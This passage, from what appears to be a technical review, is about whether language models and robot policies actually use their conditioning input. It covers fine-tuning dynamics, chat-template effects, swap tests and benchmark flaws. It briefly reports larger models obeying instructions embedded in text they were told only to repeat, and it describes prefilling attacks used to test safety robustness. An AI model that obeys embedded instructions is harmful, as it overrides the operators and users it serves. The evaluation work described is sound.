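The bits-back argument therefore doesn't apply here. Under log loss, a model with unlimited capacity and data uses c whenever c is informative. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) makes the same point for an autoencoder. In its design, a separate part of the objective already accounts for the code, so the final decoder always does at least as well by using the code, however expressive the decoder is.

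So if greater capacity leads to neglect of an instruction, it must do so by some other means. There seem to be four possible routes:

1. The objective charges for using the input, as it does in a variational autoencoder. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such charge. (Some remedies for collapse do the opposite and force a minimum amount of information through the code.)
2. The objective is indifferent to the input, as with the image generators' noise, a flag that never varies or a scorer that gives the same marks whatever the flag. Capacity matters here only because the model has to be good enough to succeed without the input.
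3. The input is redundant with what the model knows, and a larger model knows more.
4. Data or optimization falls short. A large model can memorise the answers to its training examples, as in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, or training can get stuck in a solution that ignores the input.

The redundancy route depends most directly on model size. Suppose every training question comes with a document that contains the correct answer. A small model that would give the right answer a probability of 10% from memory can reduce its loss by 3.3 bits by reading the document. A larger model that would give it 95% can reduce its loss by only 0.07 bits, so training pushes it much less strongly toward using the document. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall improves with size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion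 parameters.

This applies to facts, which stay the same across conversations, but not to an operator's choice of flag, unless the model can infer the flag from the request. Larger models are also better at understanding instructions, which should make them use c more. We can't tell from theory which effect is stronger.

### Early tests across model sizes

The best-known evidence that larger models ignore more comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They trained T5 models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters to answer questions using retrieved passages. They then changed the answers in the passages, for instance replacing Germany with Taiwan as the country on which the United States declared war in 1917. For questions that a model had originally answered correctly, they counted how often it kept the old answer and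 how often it switched to the new one. Of these two outcomes, the share in which the model kept the old answer rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, on questions that were in the training set or whose answers appeared there.

The training data explain much of this. The retrieved passages often lacked the answer, and the worse the retrieval, the more the models relied on memory. When Longpre and colleagues added training examples with altered passages, the old answer's share on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Even before that change, the share was only 1.5% on test questions whose answers had not appeared in training. The models were mostly repeating answers learned during fine-tuning, which fits the memorisation route better than a general tendency of large models to ignore documents.

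Memo Trap shows a similar effect with instructions. It is one of eleven winning tasks from a contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger language models perform worse (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). A typical prompt is an instruction to write a quote ending in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model must choose between "heavy" and the familiar "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with size, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to larger models remembering common text better and relying less on the prompt.

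Larger models failed another task for nearly the opposite reason. Models were instructed to repeat or capitalise some sentences and not to follow any instructions inside them. Mid-sized models did this fairly well, but larger ones began to follow the embedded instructions. They neglected the first instruction because they had become more responsive to the later ones.

These trends did not all continue. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, up to 540 billion parameters, and found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell and then recovered as the models grew. The recovery on Memo Trap was weak, and even with a worked example in the prompt, the largest model was not much better than one with a billion parameters. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for models with at least 8 billion parameters. In *Inverse Scaling in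 Test-Time Compute* (2025), longer reasoning improved the Memo Trap scores of o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower with extended reasoning than without it.

Another well-known result suggests the opposite, that larger models ignore less of the prompt. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models labelled examples in the prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and swapped the labels. A model that follows the examples should now call a good review negative. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. When all the labels were swapped, the large model text-davinci-002's accuracy, measured by the ordinary labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was usually following the examples.

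*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found the same trend in four newer models. It measured how strongly each model favoured the reversed label over the ordinary one, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It also compared the part of this preference that followed the words' meaning with the part that followed the examples.

| Parameters | Influence of meaning relative to examples | Preference for the reversed label, in nats |
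| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.92 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 0.88 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | +1.05 |

Training also affects whether a model ignores its input. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM worse at following reversed labels. They scored the models by the ordinary labels, so a lower score meant a model was following the reversed ones. The original models got as low as 31% accuracy, while the tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability. Because the symbols had no meaning to rely on, the models had to learn from the examples.

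### What newer tests add

Work from 2026 suggests that whether larger models ignore more of their context depends on what the context contains. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) told 18 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families false things, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 styles of phrasing. Larger models tended to accept the falsehoods less often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models less often than base models. These models relied less on the context, but that is hardly a fault when the user is wrong.

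*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that in two older model families, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest models were four times more resistant than the smallest to false claims in the context. But they were also twice as likely to copy arbitrary words from it.

Worked examples again influenced models more than claims did. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several examples that followed a false scientific rule, with hints in the text that the rule was somebody's personal theory. The right response was to ignore the rule, and a model's score was how often it gave the true answer instead of the one the rule implied. Removing the examples raised the score by about 30 percentage points on average, but removing the statement of the rule raised it by only 7.5. The score fell from 27.6% for the Qwen3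 base model with 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% for the one with 14 billion, even though the larger model was much better at ordinary learning from examples. This drop is small, and the differences between developers' models were much larger, from 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Larger models may plausibly give less weight to an unsupported claim that contradicts what they learned in training, and more weight to a consistent pattern. That would fit the results for both the altered passages and the reversed labels. But models that read documents don't generally favor what they learned in training over the text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source 94 to 100% of the time when it contradicted what they had learned.

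None of these experiments tests an operator's instruction, which usually asks for a kind of behaviour rather than contradicting a fact. *IFHierBench* (2026) comes closer by testing instructions nested inside other instructions. At the deepest level, GPT-5.5 satisfied every requirement in 35.3% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 22.7%, while no other model exceeded 6%. *IFHierBench* attributes these two models' lead to parameter count and the amount of training data, but this is a guess, as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those numbers. The task also measures a model's skill as much as its reliance on the instructions, since a model may try to follow a complicated instruction and fail.

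*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) better separates a model's general ability to follow instructions from its tendency to ignore them when another instruction conflicts. It scored models on following a high-priority instruction alone, then again with a conflicting lower-priority instruction, and divided the second score by the first. The ratio rose sharply from the smallest GPT model tested to GPT-5, which came close to full compliance. It rose slightly with size in the Mistral family and fell in Qwen. In Llama it stayed almost flat from 3 to 70 billion parameters, although the larger models were much better at following instructions when nothing conflicted with them. A developer who moves from the small Llama to the large one can expect better answers overall, but about the same proportional drop in compliance when a user contradicts the system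 prompt.

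## Tracking use of context during fine-tuning

The comparisons so far were mostly between finished models. Reliance on the conditioning input c can also rise and fall within a single training run, so testing only before and after training can miss the change. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on general instructions and tested them every 50 steps. In most of their tests, c is a passage of background text and x is a question about it. The models' use of the passage rose steeply at first and then declined, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving.

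### A rise and a fall in one run

Goyal and colleagues used three models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, and three public collections of instructions and answers, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Training lasted up to two epochs, or passes through the data. They measured the models' reliance on context using inputs that contradict what the models had learned in pretraining.

| Test | Material | Example | Answer from c | Answer from memory |
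| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World facts | 400 questions about invented events | After an earthquake in 2030, Afghanistan moves its capital | Herat | Kabul |
| Biographies | Lives of 500 real people, with names or achievements swapped | Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| Quotes | The Memo Trap task | An instruction to end "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts" | thoughts | words |

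The score is the share of outputs that contain the answer from c. Older tests of this kind often replaced only some occurrences of a name, so the passage contradicted itself, or put the answer at the start of the passage, where it was easy to find. The new tests avoid both problems.

As Llama2-7B trained on TULU, its score on world facts rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. Its score on quotes rose from 40% to 70% before falling, and the peak came well before the end of the first epoch. Meanwhile, its average score on four standard benchmarks, which cover maths, general knowledge, science questions and reading comprehension, kept rising. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion. It appeared with all three datasets and all three model families, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training small matrices added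 to the network.

The reading benchmark, SQuAD, didn't reveal the decline because its passages are factually accurate, so a model that answers partly from memory can still do well on it.

Caution about falsehoods can't fully explain the decline, though a model may be right to doubt a passage in which Fermi paints the Mona Lisa. Goyal and colleagues found a similar decline when they added "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the prompt. The quotes test, moreover, contains no false claim, only an unusual instruction.

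Even after the decline, a model sometimes relied on context at least as much as it had before fine-tuning. In one summary of the results, Llama2-7B's reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. A developer who tested only the first and last checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) would see a small gain and miss the 60% peak. The 2025 conference version has a milder subtitle, which changes fine-tuning "can worsen" reliance to "may not actually improve" it.

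### Which training examples cause the decline

Goyal and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause, mostly using Llama2-7B and Alpaca.

They first suspected that the models were memorising facts from the fine-tuning data that contradicted the test passages. About 5% of Alpaca examples mention countries or their capitals, but removing them did not prevent the decline on a test about capitals. The models had therefore become more inclined to answer from memory even about facts absent from the fine-tuning data.

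Reliance on context still rose and then fell when every training example included context, even on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. Examples without context therefore don't fully explain the fall, though they make up about 70% of Alpaca and may teach the model to answer from memory.

The decline in reliance on context depended on whether the model needed the passage to predict the answer. Goyal and colleagues measured how well a model could predict each training answer without the context, and discarded the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict. With this filter, reliance barely declined on Alpaca and did not decline on SQuAD. Filtering also reduces the number of training steps, but this probably explains little of the effect, since the decline normally starts well before the end of one epoch.

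The filter tests whether the context is redundant in each example. Before training, a developer can run the model once on each example without its context and measure the loss on the answer.

The context in a fine-tuning example can be redundant in two ways. The model may already know the answer, as when a passage about Lionel Messi's career accompanies a question about which country Messi plays for. The earlier words of the answer can also reveal what the context says, because in fine-tuning the model predicts each word after seeing the correct previous words. If the task is to list the top five scorers from a given country, the first name reveals the country, and the model can predict the other four without using the context. A refusal probably works the same way. Once the model has seen "I can't help with", it hardly needs the safety flag to predict the rest, so it learns to use the flag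 only from the first few words.

### Why the gradient changes direction

To explain why reliance rises before it falls, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input has three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The correct answer is always the context token. The attention head gives the tokens weights a_c, a_s and a_r, which sum to one, and the model scores the possible answers as follows:

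scores = a_c v(c) + a_s v(s) + a_r v(r)

Here v(c) is the list of answer scores that the context token contributes, and v(s) and v(r) are the corresponding lists for the other two tokens. In the main result, these lists are fixed and training adjusts only the attention. All context tokens share one component and all subject tokens share another, so a single update can shift attention towards contexts or subjects in general.

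The training data contain context-critical examples, whose subject gives no hint of the answer, and redundant examples, whose fact the model memorised in pretraining. For a redundant example, v(s) favours the correct answer more strongly than v(c) does. Training then goes through these steps:

1. At first the model does badly on the critical examples, so they dominate the gradient, which moves attention towards the context.
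2. As the model learns to read the context, the critical examples have less influence. Under log loss, an example pushes up the score of its correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.05.
3. The redundant examples now have the larger influence. Attending to the subject reduces their loss further, because memory predicts their answers more strongly than the context does. The gradient therefore moves attention back towards the subject.
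4. In a test where c and s point to different answers, the probability of the context's answer relative to the remembered one rises after the first update and falls after the second.

The proof covers only these two updates, for a suitable learning rate and with at least as many critical examples as redundant ones. It shows that the reversal can happen, but not how large it would be in a real model. In Llama2-7B, attention to the context, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell. Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about this, because information from the context also spreads to other tokens in a deep network.

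The analysis also finds that adding examples of pure recall, with no context, increases the push towards the subject. If training can also change v(s), the model starts to memorise the answers to the critical examples, so these gradually become redundant too. This is the same memorisation route as in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, but here it occurs within a single fine-tuning run.

### Repairs to the training data and weights

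Filtering worked best, but it lowered benchmark scores compared with training on all of Alpaca. It also requires data in which the context is separate from the question, and many instruction datasets mix the two.

Goyal and colleagues also tried adding passages with altered answers, as Longpre and colleagues had done. When they added passages equal to 10% of Alpaca, reliance on context improved clearly for the biographies, which resemble the added data, but not for the quotes. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, probably because the added passages discouraged answers that agree with the facts. Adding only 1% to TULU did not affect accuracy on SQuAD, but it also did not prevent most of the decline in reliance.

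Another repair trained only the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends, and froze the weights more involved in storing facts. This helped on world facts but not on biographies or quotes, and it could reduce benchmark scores. None of these repairs restored reliance on context in general, so a developer who tries one should test it on a kind of conflict not in the training data.

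### Ability that the chat format hides

A fine-tuned model that uses its context less may have lost the ability to use it, or may still have the ability but not use it in some situations. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found evidence for the second possibility. They gave models a long irrelevant text with one sentence inserted, such as advice to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and then asked about that sentence. They measured recall, the share of the inserted sentence's keywords that appear in the first 100 tokens of the answer. They compared eight pretrained models from five families with their official fine-tuned versions.

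Most of the models had lower recall after fine-tuning when tested with the chat template, the markers that divide a prompt into the user's part and the assistant's part. When Wang and colleagues removed the markers, recall improved, and in some cases it was better than before fine-tuning.

| Model | Recall with the template | With the template and steered attention | Without the template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
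| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.921 | 0.938 | 0.958 |

Removing the chat template's markers changes the input but not the weights, so it could not have restored an ability that fine-tuning had erased. The model therefore still had the ability to find the sentence, but the chat format was masking it. Users are still affected, since deployed assistants normally use the template, but the ability should be easier to recover than if it had been erased.

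Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning biases models against text marked as the user's, because many training answers hardly depend on that text. In the attention heads they examined, the template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the assistant's. They then reduced the attention weight on everything except the user's text. This recovered 45% of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 31% for the smaller one, but slightly lowered scores on DROP, a test that combines reading with arithmetic. Attention can't be the whole cause, because the shift also appeared in models with perfect recall at the lengths tested.

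Their main fix is to add a special marker, called an indicator token, to the end of instructions whose answers depend on the user's text. They used a small fine-tuned model to measure the attention from each training answer to the user's text, and marked the instructions that scored above 0.6. Only 10% of instructions in ShareGPT scored that high, along with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. At test time, users add the same marker when they want the model to rely on the text they supply.

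| Training data and model | Recall, ordinary training | Recall with indicator | MT-Bench, ordinary training | MT-Bench with indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT, Llama-2-7B | 0.338 | 0.701 | 6.49 | 5.74 |
| ShareGPT, Llama-3-8B | 0.896 | 0.940 | 7.44 | 7.16 |
| UltraChat, Llama-2-7B | 0.985 | 0.973 | 5.71 | 5.81 |
| WizardLM, Llama-2-7B | 0.738 | 0.925 | 5.78 | 6.23 |

The indicator improved SQuAD scores in all nine combinations of model and data, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. In three of them, it lowered scores on MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality judged by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues warn that the indicator may also pick up the style of the marked examples, especially when there are few of them. That could explain why the largest MT-Bench loss came with ShareGPT, which had the smallest share of marked instructions.

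*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka et al., 2026) examines the same distinction between masked and lost ability by looking inside models. It compares three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on false claims, such as that Messi plays basketball. Some claims are a single sentence, while others come in a coherent passage with supporting detail.

| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after | Passage, before | Passage, after |
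| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The figures show how often the models followed the claim. Tuning made them much less likely to follow a bare assertion, but they still usually followed a detailed passage. Largely the same attention heads controlled whether the models followed the context before and after tuning. Turning off the five heads that most favoured the context made the pretrained models follow one-sentence claims 31 to 83 points less often, while turning off random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly these heads act rather than replacing them.

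These results also suggest that the decline is less severe in some newer models, at least for passages that read well. But testing only before and after tuning can't show whether models relied on the context more at some point during tuning.

### Learning from context that appears and then fades

Small transformers can almost completely stop using context if they train for long enough. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on sequences of handwritten characters and labels from Omniglot. Each sequence had eight labelled drawings followed by one to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the one to classify, so the model could copy their label. But every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead.

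To find out which it was doing, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in the test sequences, so that only the context revealed the right label. Accuracy rose well above the 50% expected from guessing and later fell back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas the new runs lasted up to 50 million.

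The models first learned to use the context, even though it adds no information for a model that knows the labels. One copying rule works for every character, so it is quicker to learn than 1,600 labels. Memorisation may eventually replace copying because a new drawing never quite matches the ones in the context, which leaves copying slightly less certain. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* by putting the exact drawing to be classified into the context. Both a two-layer model and a 12-layer one then kept using the context.

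The 2025 experiments also showed that the two-layer models still depended partly on the context by the end of training. They had memorized which label belonged to each character, but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. If the context paired the two labels with the wrong characters, the models gave the memorized label. Removing the context would have made them fail, suggesting that they relied on it heavily, even though they no longer followed its pairings of labels with characters. A test that changes the context's content, such as a swap test, reveals this.

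The final strategy also shared parts with the one it replaced. The second layer copied a label from the context throughout, while the first layer changed how it selected the label. This sharing helped the models learn to use context in the first place. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that the simplest parts of a memorising solution already approximate the general one, so a model generalises on its way to memorising.

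Making the 2023 models deeper had no consistent effect. Wider models and data with more characters slowed the fading. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop it if the penalty was not too strong. Applying weight decay only to the feed-forward or image-processing layers also helped, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. Restricting weight decay to certain layers resembles the selective penalty of Yin and colleagues.

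Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and natural text has many rare items, which delay the fading. Their training runs were also much longer, relative to the amount of data, than ordinary fine-tuning. The decline that Goyal and colleagues found began within one epoch, perhaps because the model had already memorised the answers during pretraining.

### Models that depend on context too much

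Training can also produce the opposite failure. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi reported in *Information Abundance Paradox* (August 2026) that training with informative context can leave a model unable to do well without it. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and none, four or all of them were from the question's field.

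Training with more relevant documents improved accuracy when the test documents supported the correct answer. But it lowered accuracy when there were no test documents, and made the models easier to mislead when the documents supported a wrong answer. The training prompts always contained the same number of documents, so these effects came from the documents' relevance, not the length of the prompt.

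A similar effect appeared in pretraining. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books and varied only how much text the model could see at once. Performance on general questions without supporting documents was best with a window of about 2,000 tokens and declined with longer windows. The larger models showed the same pattern, though even 750 million parameters is small by current standards.

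Their explanation is that a model has less need to store information it can read. When relevant documents were present, the training gradient in the feed-forward layers, which are associated with stored facts, weakened relative to the gradient in the attention layers. Training only the attention layers made the models more dependent on the documents, while training only the feed-forward layers made them less dependent. This fits the partial success Goyal and colleagues had from training only the query and key matrices.

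*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a related problem with adding new facts to a model. Gradient descent can tie a fact to other text that was present when the model learned it, so the model fails to recall the fact when that text is missing.

The models started with different knowledge, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the decline in reliance. Goyal and colleagues' redundant passages repeated facts that the model already knew, so answering from memory was easy. If a document supplies knowledge that the model lacks, reading it may be easier than learning the facts.

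Mixing examples with and without supporting text can limit both problems. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained three models on examples with supporting text and again on examples without it. Training with text raised average accuracy on questions that came with text by about 5.5 points, but weakened recall on questions that didn't. A roughly equal mix gave the best balance for a single model. It worked better still to keep two models and choose between them based on whether the prompt contained supporting text, but this requires maintaining both.

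### What to log and when to stop

Training loss and ordinary benchmarks do not show these changes, so a developer has to measure reliance on context separately during the run. Goyal and colleagues measured it every 50 steps, which is a reasonable starting point for fine-tuning of similar length. A developer who tests only once per epoch can easily miss an early peak in reliance.

| What to measure | What it can reveal |
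| --- | --- |
| How often the model follows c when c contradicts its memory | A decline in reliance |
| Accuracy without c, on questions the model should know | Too much dependence on c |
| The same tests with and without the chat template | An ability that the format masks |
| Loss on the correct answer with c and without it | How many bits the model gains from c |
| Ordinary benchmarks | The cost of stopping early |

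The tests should be small enough to run often. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, such as Herat and Kabul, takes less compute than generating and grading long responses. It also prevents a change in the style of the answers from being mistaken for a change in reliance on the context.

A single good result is not enough to choose a checkpoint. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether OLMo3-32B would solve a subtraction problem or continue a pattern in the earlier answers. If the worked examples had the answers 1, 2 and 3, the model might answer 4 to the next problem, 68 − 60. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although ordinary benchmarks were stable. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Fine-tuning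 may be steadier, but looking for a high score across several neighbouring checkpoints is still sensible.

The choice of checkpoint can also affect safety. Wen and colleagues gave two OLMo3 checkpoints the same further training, including 1,000 safety examples, and then tested both with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The checkpoint that had done well on their small tests was robust in 53% of cases. The one that had done badly was robust in 21%, even though it had trained on more data.

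A practical rule is to set a minimum benchmark score before training, then choose the checkpoint above it with the highest sustained reliance on c. For facts in retrieved documents, the developer should also set a minimum accuracy without c. If no checkpoint meets these conditions, training longer is unlikely to help, since reliance on c usually kept falling in Goyal and colleagues' runs. It makes more sense to remove some of the examples that the model can answer without c, or add examples in which c determines the answer, and train again from a checkpoint before the decline. The final check should use a different kind of conflict from the one that guided these choices, because better use of altered biographies did not make the models better at following an instruction to change a quote.

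## Testing whether a trained model uses the input

A developer can test whether a finished model uses the conditioning input c, even without a record of how the model's reliance on c changed during training. The six tests below are in rough order of the resources they need, from least to most. All six require requests for which the correct output depends on c.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Result that counts as neglect |
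| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove c | Outputs that the model can produce from x alone | Whether the content of c matters, since a missing input can disrupt a model in other ways | The outputs hardly change |
| Swap c for another value | Whether the content of c affects the output | Small effects, unless the sample is large | The output still fits the old value |
| Set c against x or known facts | Which source prevails when they disagree | Use of c when nothing contradicts it | The model follows c no more often than it would without c |
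| Sweep c through its range | Values of c that the model treats alike | Errors on single requests that cancel out in the average | The response stays flat where the correct one changes |
| Compare the output's probability with and without c | Effects too small to change the chosen answer | Whether the effect matters in practice | The model gains only a small fraction of the bits that c is worth |
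| Train a shuffled-label control | Whether the response to c depends on a learned link between c and the output | Little, if the control works well, but it takes a second training run | Swapping c affects the model no more than the control |

A developer should put a number on "hardly" and "small" before running the test, because no standard cut-off exists. For example, the cut-off could be a fifth of the change that a correct model would show.

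### High scores without the command

A model can score well on a robot benchmark without using its instructions. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, tested a model with 0.09 billion parameters and no language encoder, so it couldn't read commands. It scored at or near the best published results on LIBERO, where a model can often infer the task from the scene.

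Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved slightly. In one demonstration, they told the robot to put salad dressing in a basket, then replaced that command with strings such as "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, first noticed the problem when they reworded the commands. The success rate of the policy OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%, whereas changes to the robot's starting position cut it to 37.2%. But a policy can do well on reworded commands either by understanding them or by ignoring them. They therefore tried blank commands, which left OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO Object largely unchanged. They also changed the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policy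 tended to carry out the original task.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, give exact figures for removing the command.

| Policy | Average with commands | Average without | LIBERO Object without | LIBERO Goal without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 56.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 3.4% |

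OpenVLA-OFT clearly needs the command on LIBERO Goal, where the same scene is used for ten goals, so Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore commands completely is too strong. They saw a significant drop only on LIBERO Long, so which tasks depend on the command seems to vary between setups. The average of 69.1% combines near-total neglect of the command on Object with heavy reliance on it on Goal, which is a good reason to report each group of tasks separately.

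The low scores for π0 are harder to interpret, because it may rely on the command or an empty command may disrupt it. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every command with a generic one such as "do something", and π0 succeeded only 26.25% of the time. This makes it less likely that the low scores came from disruption by an empty command, though "do something" is also unusual and could disrupt the model too.

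### Removing everything or removing one rule

The same ambiguity arises when testing whether models use safety policies. *LPG* (2026) examined three guardrail models, which judge whether a text breaks any rule in a written policy. Removing the whole policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points, as the models began to judge most texts safe. By this test, all three models used the policy.

The second test removed only the rules that each unsafe text broke, so that "safe" became the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this job, switched in only 36%. Its verdicts apparently depended more on whether the prompt contained a policy than on which rules were in the policy. Deleting the whole system prompt would not have revealed this on its own.

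### Swapping the input

A swap test avoids the missing-input problem by replacing c with another real value. Since x stays the same, any systematic difference in the output must come from c. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) builds robot scenes in which several goals are possible from the same starting state, then compares commands that differ in exactly one respect. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses six to twelve commands per task, some of which change only the route or how far to open something. A trial counts as a success only if the robot meets every requirement.

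A useful test measures both how often the model does what the new c requires and how often it falls back on its usual behaviour. When Fang and colleagues gave policies a new but feasible command for a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out in 0.4% of trials and did the scene's training task in 78.6%. The figures for π0.5 were 13.2% and 60.9%.

A low score on the new task could also mean that the policy lacks the skill. Fang and colleagues checked this by removing the object involved in the scene's usual task and keeping the new commands the same. Average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so policies had been failing some tasks they could do because the familiar object was present. The remaining failures may well reflect a lack of skill.

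A change in the output is not enough to pass, because the new output may also be wrong. *ManipScope* (2026) concludes that a robot's sensitivity to the command doesn't show that it is pursuing the right goal. Changing "strict" to "permissive" on the locked-car request should turn the assistant's refusal into useful instructions, so a politer refusal would still fail.

### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

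Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the swap test for tasks whose input has two parts. One such task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis. It must judge whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The test has three steps:

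1. Run the model on the original pairs and keep those that it doesn't label neutral.
2. Replace each premise with the premise of a randomly chosen example. "The dog barked" has no bearing on whether some men were shuffled around, so the correct label is now neutral.
3. Count how often the model's label changes, averaged over five random replacements.

The test needs no new labels, but it assumes that random pairs are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand for each of ten datasets, and the assumption held for 92% to 100% of each dataset's pairs. They dropped an eleventh dataset, SNLI, because the assumption held for only 70% of its pairs. SNLI's sentences come from image captions and often mention the same kinds of people, so a random premise could still contradict the hypothesis.

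The scores of the fine-tuned text models depended more on the dataset than on the model.

| Dataset | Task | Labels or answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | Natural language inference | 97.0–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 97.6–99.5% |
| PAWS | Recognising paraphrases | 78.7–100% |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | 46.9–81.8% |

MNLI has a known shortcut, since models trained on its hypotheses alone reached up to 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Models trained on only part of the input also did very well on the reading datasets, but the full models still used both parts there. A partial-input model, such as a robot policy trained without commands, can therefore show that a shortcut exists but not that the full model uses it.

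Accuracy can even rise as attentiveness falls. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its labels on MNLI after the swap when its prompt had no worked examples. With three sets of examples, it was more accurate but changed only 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark, which would explain both results, but they couldn't inspect its training data.

Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised T5-large's score on the MNLI swap test from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model had trained on the same kind of swap that the test uses, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. A model can also pass by checking whether the two parts of a pair share any words, because randomly paired parts seldom do. A harder test for a safety instruction would swap it for an opposite rule on the same subject.

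### How many requests a swap test needs

Suppose a developer sends the assistant 500 borderline requests with the strict instruction and 500 different ones with the permissive instruction. It refuses 62% of the first set and 58% of the second. The 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 500) ≈ 0.061

The difference is therefore 4 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from about −2 to +10 points, a range too wide to distinguish weak reliance on the input from none.

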